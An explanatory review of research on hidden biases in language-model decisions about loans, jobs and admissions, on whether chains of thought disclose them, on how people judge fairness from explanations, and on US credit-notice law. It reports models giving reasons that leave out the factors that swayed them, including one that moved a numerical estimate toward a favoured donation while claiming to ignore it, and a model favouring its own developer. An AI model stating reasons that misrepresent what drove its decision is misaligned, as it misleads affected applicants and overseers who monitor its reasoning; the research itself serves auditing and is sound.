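McNemar's test checks whether decisions flip in one direction more often than chance would explain. Suppose a bank runs 1,000 loan files through its model, each once with a woman's name and once with a man's. The decision is the same for 900 files. Of the other 100, 65 are approved only with the woman's name and 35 only with the man's. If the model favoured neither sex, a split at least this uneven would occur three or four times in 1,000. The approval rate is higher with the woman's name by (65 − 35) / 1,000, or three percentage points.

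The second condition is that the model cites the factor as a reason in at most 30% of its responses to the cases where its decision flipped. Repeating the applicant's details doesn't count as citing the factor.

The search has six steps:

1. A program sorts the cases into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each group.
2. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 cases, without seeing any decisions, and proposes factors that might matter, with instructions for adding and removing each one.
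3. A second language model writes the paired versions. A third discards factors whose versions also differ in other ways, which removed 42% of the candidates.
4. The program runs the model under test on the original cases and drops every factor that it cites in more than 30% of its responses.
5. The program tests the remaining factors on 20 cases per group and doubles this number at each stage. It drops a factor if the model cites it too often when the decision flips.
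6. After each stage it applies McNemar's test, and stops early if the evidence is already strong or has almost no chance of becoming so.

Testing many factors would produce false positives, so Arcuschin and colleagues divide the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of factors, typically between 30 and 190 for each model. The bank's split of 65 to 35 would not be uneven enough to meet this stricter threshold.

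They applied the search to seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. The models made decisions about 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions from Karvonen and Marks, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications.

### What the search found

When a loan application included a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than members of majority religions. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications, it called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in one version and said good credit outweighed it in the other.

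In another pair of applications, a 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564 asks for a loan to buy a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 refused the loan, describing the income as suspiciously high for a janitor and raising the possibility of fraud. When it described him as African American, the model approved the loan and called the same income a "strong income level". Either response would look reasonable to someone who read only that one. Across the loan applications, this bias measured six points, and the model cited ethnicity in 1.7% of the responses to flipped cases.

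| Task | Models that favoured women | Models that favoured racial or ethnic minorities | Other unverbalized biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 | Spanish language skills (1 model) |
| Loans | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | Good English (3 models), formal tone (2), minority religion (1) |
| Admissions | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 | None |

No unverbalized bias favoured men or White applicants. This matches the direction of the bias in Karvonen and Marks's results, but the effects are smaller. They range from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and average 3.4. An effect of three percentage points is a net change of about 30 decisions in 1,000.

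Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in a model's decisions, and leave it to others to decide whether a shift is unfair. An employer could have good reasons to prefer someone who speaks Spanish. Good English is harder to defend as a criterion for a loan, and it can be a proxy for ethnic origin. Gemma 3 12B's approval rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for applications in flawless English than for the same applications with grammatical errors, and it almost never gave the language as a reason.

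A model can have few unverbalized biases and still be unfair. The search found none in Grok 4.1 Fast's admissions decisions, mainly because the model mentions demographic factors so often that 87% of the candidate biases were filtered out. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions, it sometimes cited an applicant's background as a point in their favour. A reader can object to a stated reason like that, so Grok's reasoning comes closer to what Dai and colleagues want from an explanation, even if its decisions are no fairer.

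But an explanation can mention a factor without admitting its influence. In loan decisions, Grok's explanations described applicants' backgrounds as irrelevant. The formal definition counts such a dismissal as citing the factor, but elsewhere Arcuschin and colleagues list it as a weakness of their filter. If the factor did affect the decision, the dismissal was false and misled readers more than omitting the factor would have. A search that counts dismissals as disclosure will miss these cases.

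### How far to trust the results

Arcuschin and colleagues report 52 biases, and for 35 of them (67%) the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. This count makes the evidence look weaker than it is, because they calculated the intervals with a method for two unrelated samples, even though the applications in each pair differ in only one factor. For the religion effect, their interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, but McNemar's test gives a p-value below one in a million, which is consistent with an interval of about two to five points. However, stopping early when an effect looks strong tends to exaggerate its size.

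The total of 52 also overstates the variety of the biases. Six of the hiring factors are versions of gender, some of which change pronouns and others first names.

The search relies on language models at nearly every step, so the researchers tested its accuracy. On 100 responses, the model that decides whether a factor is cited agreed with human judgement 84% of the time, and when it was wrong, it tended to find citations where people found none. The researchers also instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply biases either openly or secretly. The search found 85% of the secret biases and filtered out all of the open ones. When they repeated the loan test five times on Gemma 3 12B, gender bias appeared every time and the preference for good English four times. But the search tests only factors that o3 proposes, so a short list of findings can't show that a model has no other hidden biases.

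### Whether biased answers come with biased reasoning

A different approach is to judge the reasoning itself and compare it with the answer. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested five small models and used a larger one, Llama 3 70B, to judge whether each chain of thought was biased. The questions came from BBQ, a standard set that covers 11 kinds of bias. A typical question describes two people from different groups and asks which of them committed a crime. Sometimes the text gives the answer; otherwise, the correct answer is that there isn't enough information.

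Biased reasoning and biased answers were positively correlated for most kinds of bias. The correlations for age, nationality and socioeconomic status were between about 0.30 and 0.56 in all five models, and none of the correlations reached 0.6. Rajwal and colleagues conclude that, unlike humans, models with biased decisions don't always have biased thoughts. However, they didn't test any humans. They also counted every wrong answer as biased, so the correlations probably understate the connection between biased reasoning and biased answers.

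Most wrong answers to these questions don't match the stereotype. In *BiasTrace*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on two Qwen3 models, which answered 9.63% of the questions wrongly but gave a wrong answer that matched the stereotype only 0.72% of the time. When the text contained the answer, the usual mistake was to say that there wasn't enough information. If Rajwal and colleagues' models made similar mistakes, many of their "biased" answers were just overcautious, and there is no reason to expect biased reasoning behind those.

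Ramineni and colleagues counted only stereotyped mistakes and still found that openly biased language only partly predicted them. The strongest predictor was what they call overthinking, in which the model keeps expressing self-doubt or returns to the same options more than three times. They haven't shown that overthinking causes the bias, since a confusing question could produce both. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern for gender. Some logically correct chains of thought still ended in a biased answer, and in other cases the model's answer contradicted its reasoning.

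The reasoning does, however, influence the answer. When Rajwal and colleagues inserted biased reasoning into the prompt, the answers became more biased, and unbiased reasoning usually made them less biased. The effect was weaker when the unbiased reasoning came from a different model.

Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, tested the effect of reasoning by switching it off. They gave three models with about 32 billion parameters pairs of records that differed only in sex or race, and asked them to predict income, reoffending or credit default. Without reasoning, the two predictions differed in 688 of 41,404 pairs (1.7%). With reasoning, they differed in 3,576 (8.6%), because reasoning removed 620 differences and created 3,508 new ones. When Pan and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at ten points and forced an answer, the gap between the two predictions tended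 to grow as the reasoning went on, so the chain of thought helped produce the difference.

These figures count flips in both directions, so they don't mean that reasoning made the models five times as prejudiced. The gaps between groups never changed by more than 3.5 points. They grew in four of the nine combinations of model and dataset, shrank in four and stayed about the same in one. Long reasoning can take a different course after any small change in wording, so some of the flips may be instability rather than a preference for one group. McNemar's test, as Arcuschin and colleagues use it, avoids this problem because flips in opposite directions cancel out. In Pan and colleagues' example, the reasoning openly relied on gender, so some of this bias would be visible to a reader.

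### Asking a model whether a prediction was biased

If a model doesn't mention the influence of a person's group, one could ask about it. Wang and colleagues tried this with 4,000 predictions that the chat model Qwen3-4B made about comments mentioning race. They asked two models whether each prediction relied on bias or stereotypes, and compared the answers with individual unfairness, which is the change in output when only the group changes.

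| Who judged, and how | Predictions flagged as biased | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, asked directly | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, asked directly | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, asked for the five most important words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| Length of the gradient, top half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

When Qwen3-4B was asked directly about its own predictions, the 86 it flagged were far less biased than the rest, and in all of them it had called a comment toxic. It did better when asked which five words had mattered most, where a prediction counted as flagged if one of those words named a group. The 399 predictions flagged by the much larger GPT-OSS-120B had above-average bias, but they covered only about 17% of the total unfairness. As in the earlier experiment with feature scores, the half of the predictions with the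 longest gradients contained nearly all of the unfairness.

The gradient method caught more bias in total, partly because it flagged half of the predictions while GPT-OSS-120B flagged a tenth. The 2,000 predictions it flagged were also more biased on average than the 399 flagged by GPT-OSS-120B. These results come from one kind of bias in one small model, and a current frontier model might judge better.

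### Models released in 2026

Recent tests of decisions mostly find biases in the same direction as before. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on hiring for 177 occupations. After the final stage of training, in which developers adapt a model to human preferences, models selected women 13% more often than equally qualified men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often. Across ten models compared before and after this stage, it increased the advantages for women and Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the penalty for disability.

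Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, asked 18 models to rate applicants for loans, jobs and flats from 0 to 100. On average, women received 0.4 to 0.7 points more than men, and Black applicants 0.9 to 1.6 points more than White ones. But Claude Sonnet 5 rated Black loan applicants below White ones, whereas the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 had favoured minorities in Arcuschin and colleagues' loan test. The two tests differ in many ways, but an auditor should not assume that a new version has the same biases as the old one. Chupilkin asked only for a score, so the study can't show whether the models would have disclosed these effects.

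OpenAI's newer models did better in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), which rescored CVs after changing demographic details. The changes had no statistically significant effect on the scores or rankings from GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6.1 Sol. They altered the shortlist about as much as rerunning the model did, and less than that for GPT-6.1 Sol. According to the study, such variation between runs can hide a bias, so the result doesn't prove there is none.

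The best evidence on whether 2026 models disclose what influences them concerns a different influence, the model's own preferences. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these preferences affect a model's answers to factual questions. In one test, a user asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst and mentions a possible investment. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic, its developer, than in OpenAI. It often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that its estimate was biased. GPT models showed no bias towards their own developer in this test, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

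In another test, the user asks for the number of spots on all living giraffes and adds that a donation will go to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold. Most models shifted their estimates towards that side. Claude Opus 4.6 was told that the good cause would receive the donation if the estimate was below 40 million. According to the summary of its reasoning, it resolved to ignore the donation, calculated 54 million, and then revised the figure to 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeating that it was being honest. Qwen models also shifted their estimates, but often wrote openly that they were trying to direct the donation to the good cause.

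Betley and colleagues sort responses into those that admit a bias, mention a possible bias, don't mention it or deny it. This would solve the problem with Grok's dismissals, because it separates denials from admissions. They developed most of the tests on Claude models, so the results don't rank companies fairly. The usual method was to put a misleading hint in the prompt and check whether the model admitted following it, but they say they needed new tests because recent models often ignore the hints.

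People who use these systems may see even less than the researchers did, since a refused applicant would normally receive only the final answer. For closed models, Betley and colleagues mostly had only summaries of the reasoning, and found that final answers often disclosed less than the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning with the final answer in 12 open models, using 10,506 cases in which the model had given the answer suggested by a misleading hint. The two diverged in 55.4% of cases, ranging from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

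### Concealment or omission

A factor can steer a language model's reasoning without appearing in it as a reason, so an omission does not show that the model is hiding a prejudice. A chain of thought involves many small choices, such as which fact to stress and whether to call an income strong or suspicious. If the applicant's race makes one option slightly more likely each time, the model can reach a different decision and support it with reasons that it did use. The two responses to the janitor fit this account well.

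There are two further reasons to expect models to omit influences on their decisions without concealing them. First, a model receives only one version of the application, which doesn't show that the other version would have succeeded. Second, developers train models to reason because it improves their answers, and writing down an applicant's race seldom helps a model work out whether he can repay. Consistent with this, *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) found that models, even those that specialise in reasoning, rarely mention subtle cues in images compared with explicit cues in text.

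Subtlety can't be the whole explanation, though, because the janitor's application stated his ethnicity outright. Models also differ in how much they disclose, which suggests that training matters. *Beyond Accuracy* added biasing content to arithmetic problems. The content misled GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 about equally often (1.3% and 1.2%), but GPT-4o referred to it in 13% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 75%. Yet Claude Sonnet 4 never acknowledged race or gender in the 63 résumés. Its openness about arithmetic evidently didn't extend to these subjects, which developers train models to treat carefully and which every prompt had included a warning about.

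The giraffe estimates are the hardest to explain as mere omission. The reasoning mentioned the donation and included a promise to ignore it, but the estimates still moved in the direction the donation favoured. The stated reasoning was therefore false, whether or not anything in the model amounts to an intention to deceive.

Tests that use only inputs and outputs can't establish whether a model is concealing a bias or just not mentioning it. When Arcuschin and colleagues told Gemma to keep a bias secret, their search detected it by the same signs as a bias that nobody had planted. Karvonen and Marks's correction shows that an internal representation of race influences the decision, but this can happen without the model treating race as a reason. In most hiring and loan cases, omission seems the better explanation because it accounts for the results without assuming a hidden motive.

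Whether a model hides its reasons deliberately or just fails to mention them matters to a developer who wants to monitor it by reading its reasoning, because a model that hid its reasons deliberately could hide other things too. It matters less to the applicant, who is misled about why she was refused in either case. An auditor can test for both in the same way, by running each application twice and comparing the decisions. Training the problem away is harder because, as Betley and colleagues point out, a single response doesn't reveal this kind of bias, so a training method that scores responses one at a time has nothing to penalise.

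## How people judge fairness from explanations

An explanation that accurately shows a model's bias is useful only if the reader notices the bias. Experiments measure up to three outcomes: whether people detect the bias, how fair they feel the system is, and how fair their own decisions are when they use its advice. These outcomes can diverge. For example, a loan officer might read that the bank's model deducts ten points from women, call the model unfair, and still refuse the women the model rejects.

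Deck and colleagues distinguish formal fairness, which researchers calculate from a model's behaviour, from perceived fairness, an attitude they measure with questionnaires. Perceived fairness can depend on things unrelated to bias. One study that Deck and colleagues quote found that people may consider a system fair when its decision is favourable, almost regardless of the style of explanation.

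### Four styles of explanation

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 American online workers to judge a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The model was a logistic regression trained on the COMPAS data, and race was one of its five features. Half the workers judged a version trained on the raw data, which counted being African American against a defendant. The others judged a version trained on data adjusted to remove most of this effect. Each worker saw six defendants, with explanations in one of four styles, and rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the software had made each prediction.

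| Style | What participants read | Describes |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Plus and minus signs for how much each characteristic counts | The whole model |
| Demographic | For each characteristic, the share of people in the training data with the predicted outcome | The whole model |
| Sensitivity | The changes that would reverse this prediction | One case |
| Case-based | The share of identical past defendants with the predicted outcome | One case |

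For two of the six defendants, changing only their race would have reversed the raw-data model's prediction. Participants rated the predictions about these two as less fair than the others. They also rated the raw-data model as less fair than the adjusted one. On average, then, participants noticed both the model's overall bias and the cases where that bias could decide the result.

The style of explanation affected how well people spotted those cases. Sensitivity explanations produced a larger difference in ratings between the two groups of defendants than influence explanations did (p = 0.02). This is unsurprising, because sensitivity explanations stated outright that a defendant would have received the opposite prediction if he had been Caucasian. Dodge and colleagues suggest that some styles may also be better at exposing bias in the whole model, but their results don't identify any such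 style.

Case-based explanations may also have helped readers spot the cases where race affected the prediction (p = 0.07), but readers may have objected to the weak evidence rather than to any influence of race. Race can reverse this model's prediction only in close calls, where often about half of the identical past defendants had reoffended. One reader complained that the software had compared a defendant with only 22 others, of whom little more than half had reoffended.

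Reactions also depended on what people already believed. The third of participants who considered race a fair or neutral factor in predicting crime did not rate the raw-data model as less fair. A few who saw the adjusted model worried that predictions that ignored race might not reflect reality. An explanation can therefore show clearly that a model uses race without alarming the reader.

Explanations of the whole model raised fairness ratings more among people who already trusted machine learning. One participant who read an influence explanation called the adjusted model fair "because it doesn't discriminate by race" and instead judges people by age and prior convictions. That inference is risky, since prior convictions can be a proxy for race.

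### Readers as auditors

Dodge and colleagues measured how fair people thought each prediction was. Wang and colleagues also compared such judgements with the measured individual unfairness of each prediction. They gave six annotators 48 online comments that mention race. BERT had classified half, and Qwen3-4B the other half. For each comment, an annotator first decided whether it was toxic, then saw three explanations of the model's prediction. The annotator then rated, from 1 to 5, how easy each explanation was to interpret and how much the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias.

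| Explanation method | Correlation of bias ratings with individual unfairness | Ease of interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, sign ignored | 0.43 | 2.92 |
| Attention | 0.40 | 2.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.34 | 2.78 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.25 | 2.52 |
| Gradient times input, length | 0.12 | 3.18 |
| Gradient times input, mean | −0.08 | 2.44 |

The annotators found the length of the gradient times the input easiest to interpret, but it barely helped them recognise biased predictions. This method had been among the best for Qwen3-4B when a program compared the scores with individual unfairness, so the scores contained information that the annotators failed to extract. They found attention hardest to interpret, but judged bias comparatively well with it.

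Both versions of occlusion give a word a score of the same magnitude. The only difference is that one also shows whether the word counted for or against the prediction. Annotators did slightly better without this direction, and four of the six said that leaving it out made bias easier to detect. Earlier experiments found that ignoring direction can hide which group a model harms, so the version that is easier to read may leave out information an auditor needs.

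The study was small. If each correlation is based on 48 comments, a correlation of 0.43 is compatible with a true value from about 0.17 to 0.64, so the ranking of the best methods is uncertain. Annotators also never rated bias without an explanation. Some might have guessed from the comment alone which predictions were biased, so the study can't show how much the explanations added.

### Gendered words and job-related words

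In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) tested whether explanations make people's own decisions fairer. They recruited 600 lay people, who each read 14 short biographies and decided whether each one described a professor or a teacher. Each biography came with an AI recommendation, and participants earned a bonus of five pence for every correct answer.

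The researchers had trained two models. One used words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other used words that predict a person's gender, such as "husband" and "dance". They chose biographies on which the two models agreed, so every participant saw the same recommendations. LIME highlighted the most important job-related words for a third of the participants and the gendered words for another third. The rest saw no highlights. Six of the 14 recommendations were wrong, all in line with stereotypes, because the AI mistook three female professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors.

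Participants who saw gendered words highlighted rated the AI's fairness at 2.54 out of 5, compared with 3.53 among those who saw job-related words highlighted. The gendered-word group also overrode the AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points more often, according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a McCombs School of Business summary of the study. But they were no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 58.0% with gendered highlights and 56.9% with job-related highlights, differences that could easily be due to chance.

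The explanations changed how mistakes were split between women and men. Without highlights, participants wrongly labelled 41.3% of the women professors as teachers but only 21.9% of the men, a gap of about 19 points. With gendered highlights, the gap shrank to 9.7 points, partly because participants misjudged more men. With job-related highlights, the gap grew, so the group that considered the AI fairer made less fair decisions with it, although both groups had received identical advice.

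The evidence that job-related highlights did harm is somewhat stronger than the evidence that gendered highlights helped. Participants who saw job-related highlights corrected significantly fewer of the AI's mistakes about men (p = 0.011). Those who saw gendered highlights made extra overrides that narrowed the gap, but these increases were only marginally significant, with p-values of about 0.08.

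The improvement also depended on the study's design. All of the AI's mistakes followed stereotypes, and participants who saw gendered words tended to decide against the stereotype whether or not the recommendation was right. If a model used gender to correct a bias in its data, the same reaction could undo the correction.

Perceived fairness was closely related to how often participants overrode the AI. Those who gave the AI the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who gave it the highest overrode 31%. Participants who gave lower ratings made more useful overrides but also more harmful ones, so low ratings were not a sign of better judgement. Participants gave the ratings after finishing the task, so frequent disagreement may have lowered the ratings rather than the other way round.

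Schoeffer and colleagues point out that this makes fairwashing more dangerous. A company that shows innocuous words instead of gendered ones may persuade people that its model is fair and make them less likely to correct it.

### A college instead of a sex

Words like "husband" plainly indicate gender, but many proxies are harder to recognise. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared the two cases in a study of 350 American lay people. They took real loan records and assigned each applicant a sex so that women repaid on time less often. One model used the applicant's sex, and another instead used the applicant's college, which was sometimes a women's college.

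Each participant worked with one of the two models and judged whether ten applicants, five men and five women, would repay on time. The model predicted that three of the men and two of the women would repay, so its approval rate for women was two-thirds of its rate for men. More than half of the participants also saw a chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Both models were logistic regressions, so the researchers could take these contributions directly from the models' weights.

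Participants then learned that the model had failed the American 80% rule, under which a disadvantaged group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. Some of those working with the college model also learned which colleges had mostly female students. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

The table shows how the charts and disclosures changed two results. The fairness rating measures, from 1 to 5, how strongly participants agreed that the AI was fair across genders. The parity ratio is the approval rate for women divided by the rate for men in the participants' own decisions, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

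| Change | Model uses | Fairness rating | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the chart | Sex | −0.89* | −0.13* |
| Adding the chart | College | +0.11 | −0.10* |
| Disclosing the bias to people with the chart | Sex | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Disclosing the bias and the colleges' link to sex, no chart | College | −0.42* | +0.06 |
| Disclosing the bias and the colleges' link to sex to people with the chart | College | −0.66* | +0.16* |
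| Chart and disclosure of the bias, compared with neither | Sex | −1.01* | +0.01 |
| Chart and both disclosures, compared with none of them | College | −0.46* | +0.03 |

When the chart showed sex, participants noticed the bias. Their fairness ratings fell, and many more of them gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model. Yet their approval rate for women was 13 percentage points lower than that of participants without the chart. When the chart showed the college, fairness ratings hardly changed, and the approval rate for women fell by seven points. Some participants adopted the model's assessment of the colleges, and one wrote that a women's college graduate "didn't go to a good college".

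Surprisingly, people recognised a bias and then followed it more closely. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people to rationalise unfair predictions instead of challenging them. Some participants seem to have deferred to the AI on principle. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Others may have struggled to discount the biased feature. They accepted a prediction of late repayment because the applicant had more negatives than positives, although the positives would have outweighed the negatives if her sex or college had been left out.

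The figures may overstate how much participants accepted the bias, because Goyal and colleagues counted every "neutral" answer as agreement with the model, and many participants who recognised the college bias chose this answer. The charts also raised participants' accuracy, by four points for the sex model and two for the college model. But this is weak evidence in favour of the charts, because the researchers had built the data so that women repaid less often, which meant that agreeing with a biased model improved accuracy.

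Disclosing the bias and the colleges' link to sex improved perceptions and decisions among participants who had the chart. Part of the improvement could have come from practice, because every participant received some disclosure before the second set of applicants. The improvement in decisions only made up for the chart's earlier effect. Participants who had the chart and the disclosures were about as fair in their decisions as participants who had neither, though they were much more aware of the bias. In all conditions, participants' decisions were fairer than the model's.

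People who trusted AI more at the start gave the college model higher fairness ratings, but trust made no significant difference to ratings of the sex model. People who are more likely to rely on a system may therefore be less likely to notice a proxy.

The effect may also outlast the explanations. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on bids in rental housing markets, by Xinru Wang, Chen Liang and Ming Yin, in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions even after they lost access to the model.

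### Objections to any use of sex or race

All the recommendations in these two experiments came from models whose results favoured one sex. A participant who distrusted every mention of gender would have seemed perceptive, but would also have raised a false alarm about a fair model that used gender. The experiments can't show how common such false alarms are.

The bank that awards one point for each hour worked can close the gap in approvals by adding ten points for women, but an accurate explanation of its rule would then mention sex. Schoeffer and colleagues' participants rated the AI a full point lower when it used gendered words, even though its recommendations were the same. Many people who saw only the bank's explanations would therefore probably prefer the rule without the ten points, even though it leaves the gap in approvals.

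More information can change such reactions. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people became more accepting of sensitive features after learning that leaving them out can harm marginalised groups. In other studies, people became more accepting after learning that the features made a model more accurate or evened out its error rates. Showing the approval rates for men and women beside the explanation might therefore prevent some false alarms and also expose the rule that mentions only working hours.

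### Warnings about bias

A system could also display a measure of the model's bias next to each recommendation. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 non-experts who decided whether to grant parole. The researchers built the candidates' profiles from the COMPAS data and gave every group the same criminal histories, so that participants could not learn a stereotype from them. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with AI recommendations, and some with recommendations and a chart of the model's ethnic bias.

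Participants with the chart showed significantly less ethnic bias and less sex bias than when they decided alone. The improvement in fairness over recommendations without a chart was only marginal. The second comparison is the better test of the chart, because the AI's recommendations were balanced and could have made decisions fairer by themselves. The recommendations could also explain why sex bias fell even though the chart covered only ethnicity.

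The researchers produced the bias figures in the warnings with a random number generator, so the experiment can show whether a warning makes people decide more fairly, but not whether they can use an accurate one to correct a biased model. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, where the model was biased, disclosing the bias once without a chart had no significant effect on perceptions or decisions. Daish and colleagues showed participants a warning with every recommendation, which may be harder to ignore.

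### Developers and explanations in prose

The four larger experiments all recruited lay people online. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that the real users of a tool like theirs would be judges, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were not financial experts. None of the experiments included developers, so their results are weak evidence about how well explanations help developers.

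Developers can do more than these participants could to find and remove bias. Dodge, Schoeffer and Goyal's participants saw between six and 20 cases, one at a time, and could not test the model. A developer can average explanations over thousands of cases, change the sex on a file and rerun the model, or retrain it. Noticing that the loan model used sex wasn't enough to make participants' decisions fairer, but a developer who noticed it could remove the bias instead of having to resist the model's advice case by case.

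The results for the college model are more worrying for developers, because someone who doesn't recognise a college as a proxy has no reason to remove it. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations helped people to find spurious correlations in models, but spurious correlations may be easier to recognise than proxies. Most people would wonder why the word "Posting" should indicate atheism, whereas a lender might well think that an applicant's college is relevant. A developer with records of applicants' sex could check whether college is correlated with it, but would first have to suspect that it was.

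Participants in these five experiments saw highlighted words, charts, or sentences filled in from a template, not explanations written by a language model. A chain of thought that leaves out race resembles the job-related highlights in Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment, because every reason it gives seems relevant. If readers react the same way, they will consider such decisions fairer and correct them less often.

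Prose explanations may affect readers differently from highlights, however. A fluent argument could be more persuasive than a chart, but readers might also find it easier to spot a bad reason in a sentence. Arcuschin and colleagues' pairs of responses would be good for testing this, because they include cases in which changing only the applicant's group reversed the decision. Researchers could show some readers one response from a pair and other readers both, then compare how fair the two sets of readers think the model is and whether they approve the loan.

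## What the law asks of an explanation

An American lender must tell rejected applicants its main reasons for refusing credit. A European company must explain certain automated decisions to people who ask. An American employer usually doesn't have to explain a rejection until someone accuses it of discrimination, and then it must offer a reason that a court can test. None of these explanations has to describe how the organisation treated anyone else, which limits how much discrimination even an accurate explanation can reveal.

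### Refusal notices in American lending

The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1974) forbade American lenders to discriminate by sex or marital status, and Congress added race, religion, age and other characteristics in 1976. Under the Act, lenders must also tell refused applicants the specific reasons for the refusal, or how to obtain them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sets the details in Regulation B and its official commentary.

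A lender has 30 days after an application is complete to notify the applicant of its decision. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons it gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and it can't leave out any principal reason. But the lender doesn't need to explain how or why a factor counted. It can list "length of residence" without adding that the applicant moved in too recently. The CFPB thinks that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

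Preventing discrimination was one of the original purposes of these notices. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) quotes a Senate report that called them "a strong and necessary adjunct to the antidiscrimination purpose" of the law. Courts have reasoned that lenders who know they must explain their decisions will be less likely to discriminate. The notices should also help applicants improve their credit and correct mistakes.

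If the bank in the running example were American, its letter, which cited only debt, would break these rules. Under the commentary, a lender may choose its reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant. The woman who owed £10,000 was four points below average for debt and five below for sex, the same figures that SHAP gives, so the letter would have to mention her sex.

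The commentary also allows the bank to compare the applicant with those who only just passed. Suppose they earn £40,000 and owe £8,500 on average, and 80% of them are women. The applicant is then three points below their average for debt but only two points below it for sex, because most of them also lost the ten points. Debt becomes the leading reason, and the bank might argue that sex was not a principal one.

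According to the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, age is the only protected attribute that a credit scoring system may use as a variable. Few lenders would therefore ever have to name sex in a notice to an applicant. A discriminating model is more likely to rely on proxies, and an accurate notice would name the proxy.

The reason given in a lender's letter is sometimes enough to reveal a violation. The commentary forbids lenders from penalizing applicants because their only earned income comes from a part-time job. A letter that gave part-time work as the reason would therefore reveal a violation even to a reader who didn't know that most part-time workers were women, though a letter that gave the applicant's college as the reason would not reveal one by itself.

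### Accuracy after the withdrawal of guidance

In the 2022 circular, the CFPB applied these rules to black-box models. It told lenders not to use complex algorithms that prevent them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and said that not understanding their own model was no defence. It added in a footnote that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of post-hoc explanations, because these only approximate a model, and that validation may be impossible for less interpretable models.

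The agency withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with 66 other documents. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives general reasons, mainly a wish to reduce the burden on companies, and describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The circular had only interpreted existing rules, and those rules still apply, so the reasons on a notice must still be accurate. However, the CFPB announced that it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require, and pointed to other federal regulators and the states as alternatives.

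An applicant can't check a notice against the model, and the commentary doesn't set a test that an explanation method must pass. Experiments have found errors in LIME and SHAP, so a lender that uses them could easily send inaccurate notices in good faith.

### Unequal results without intent

An accurate notice does little for the applicant if the law permits what it reveals. Until July 2026, Regulation B included an "effects test" that covered indirect discrimination, or disparate impact. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed it. The commentary now covers neutral criteria only if they are proxies designed or applied with the intention of favouring or harming a group.

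The CFPB argues from the wording of the Act, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics. The Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court has interpreted as covering disparate impact, also mentions effects by forbidding people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race or sex. The CFPB also worries that the effects test could lead lenders to consider race and sex when designing their policies, to even out the results.

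Opponents reply that congressional reports from the 1970s said courts should consider the effects of lenders' practices. They add that intentional discrimination is hard to prove, particularly in credit models that use AI. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit law covers disparate impact.

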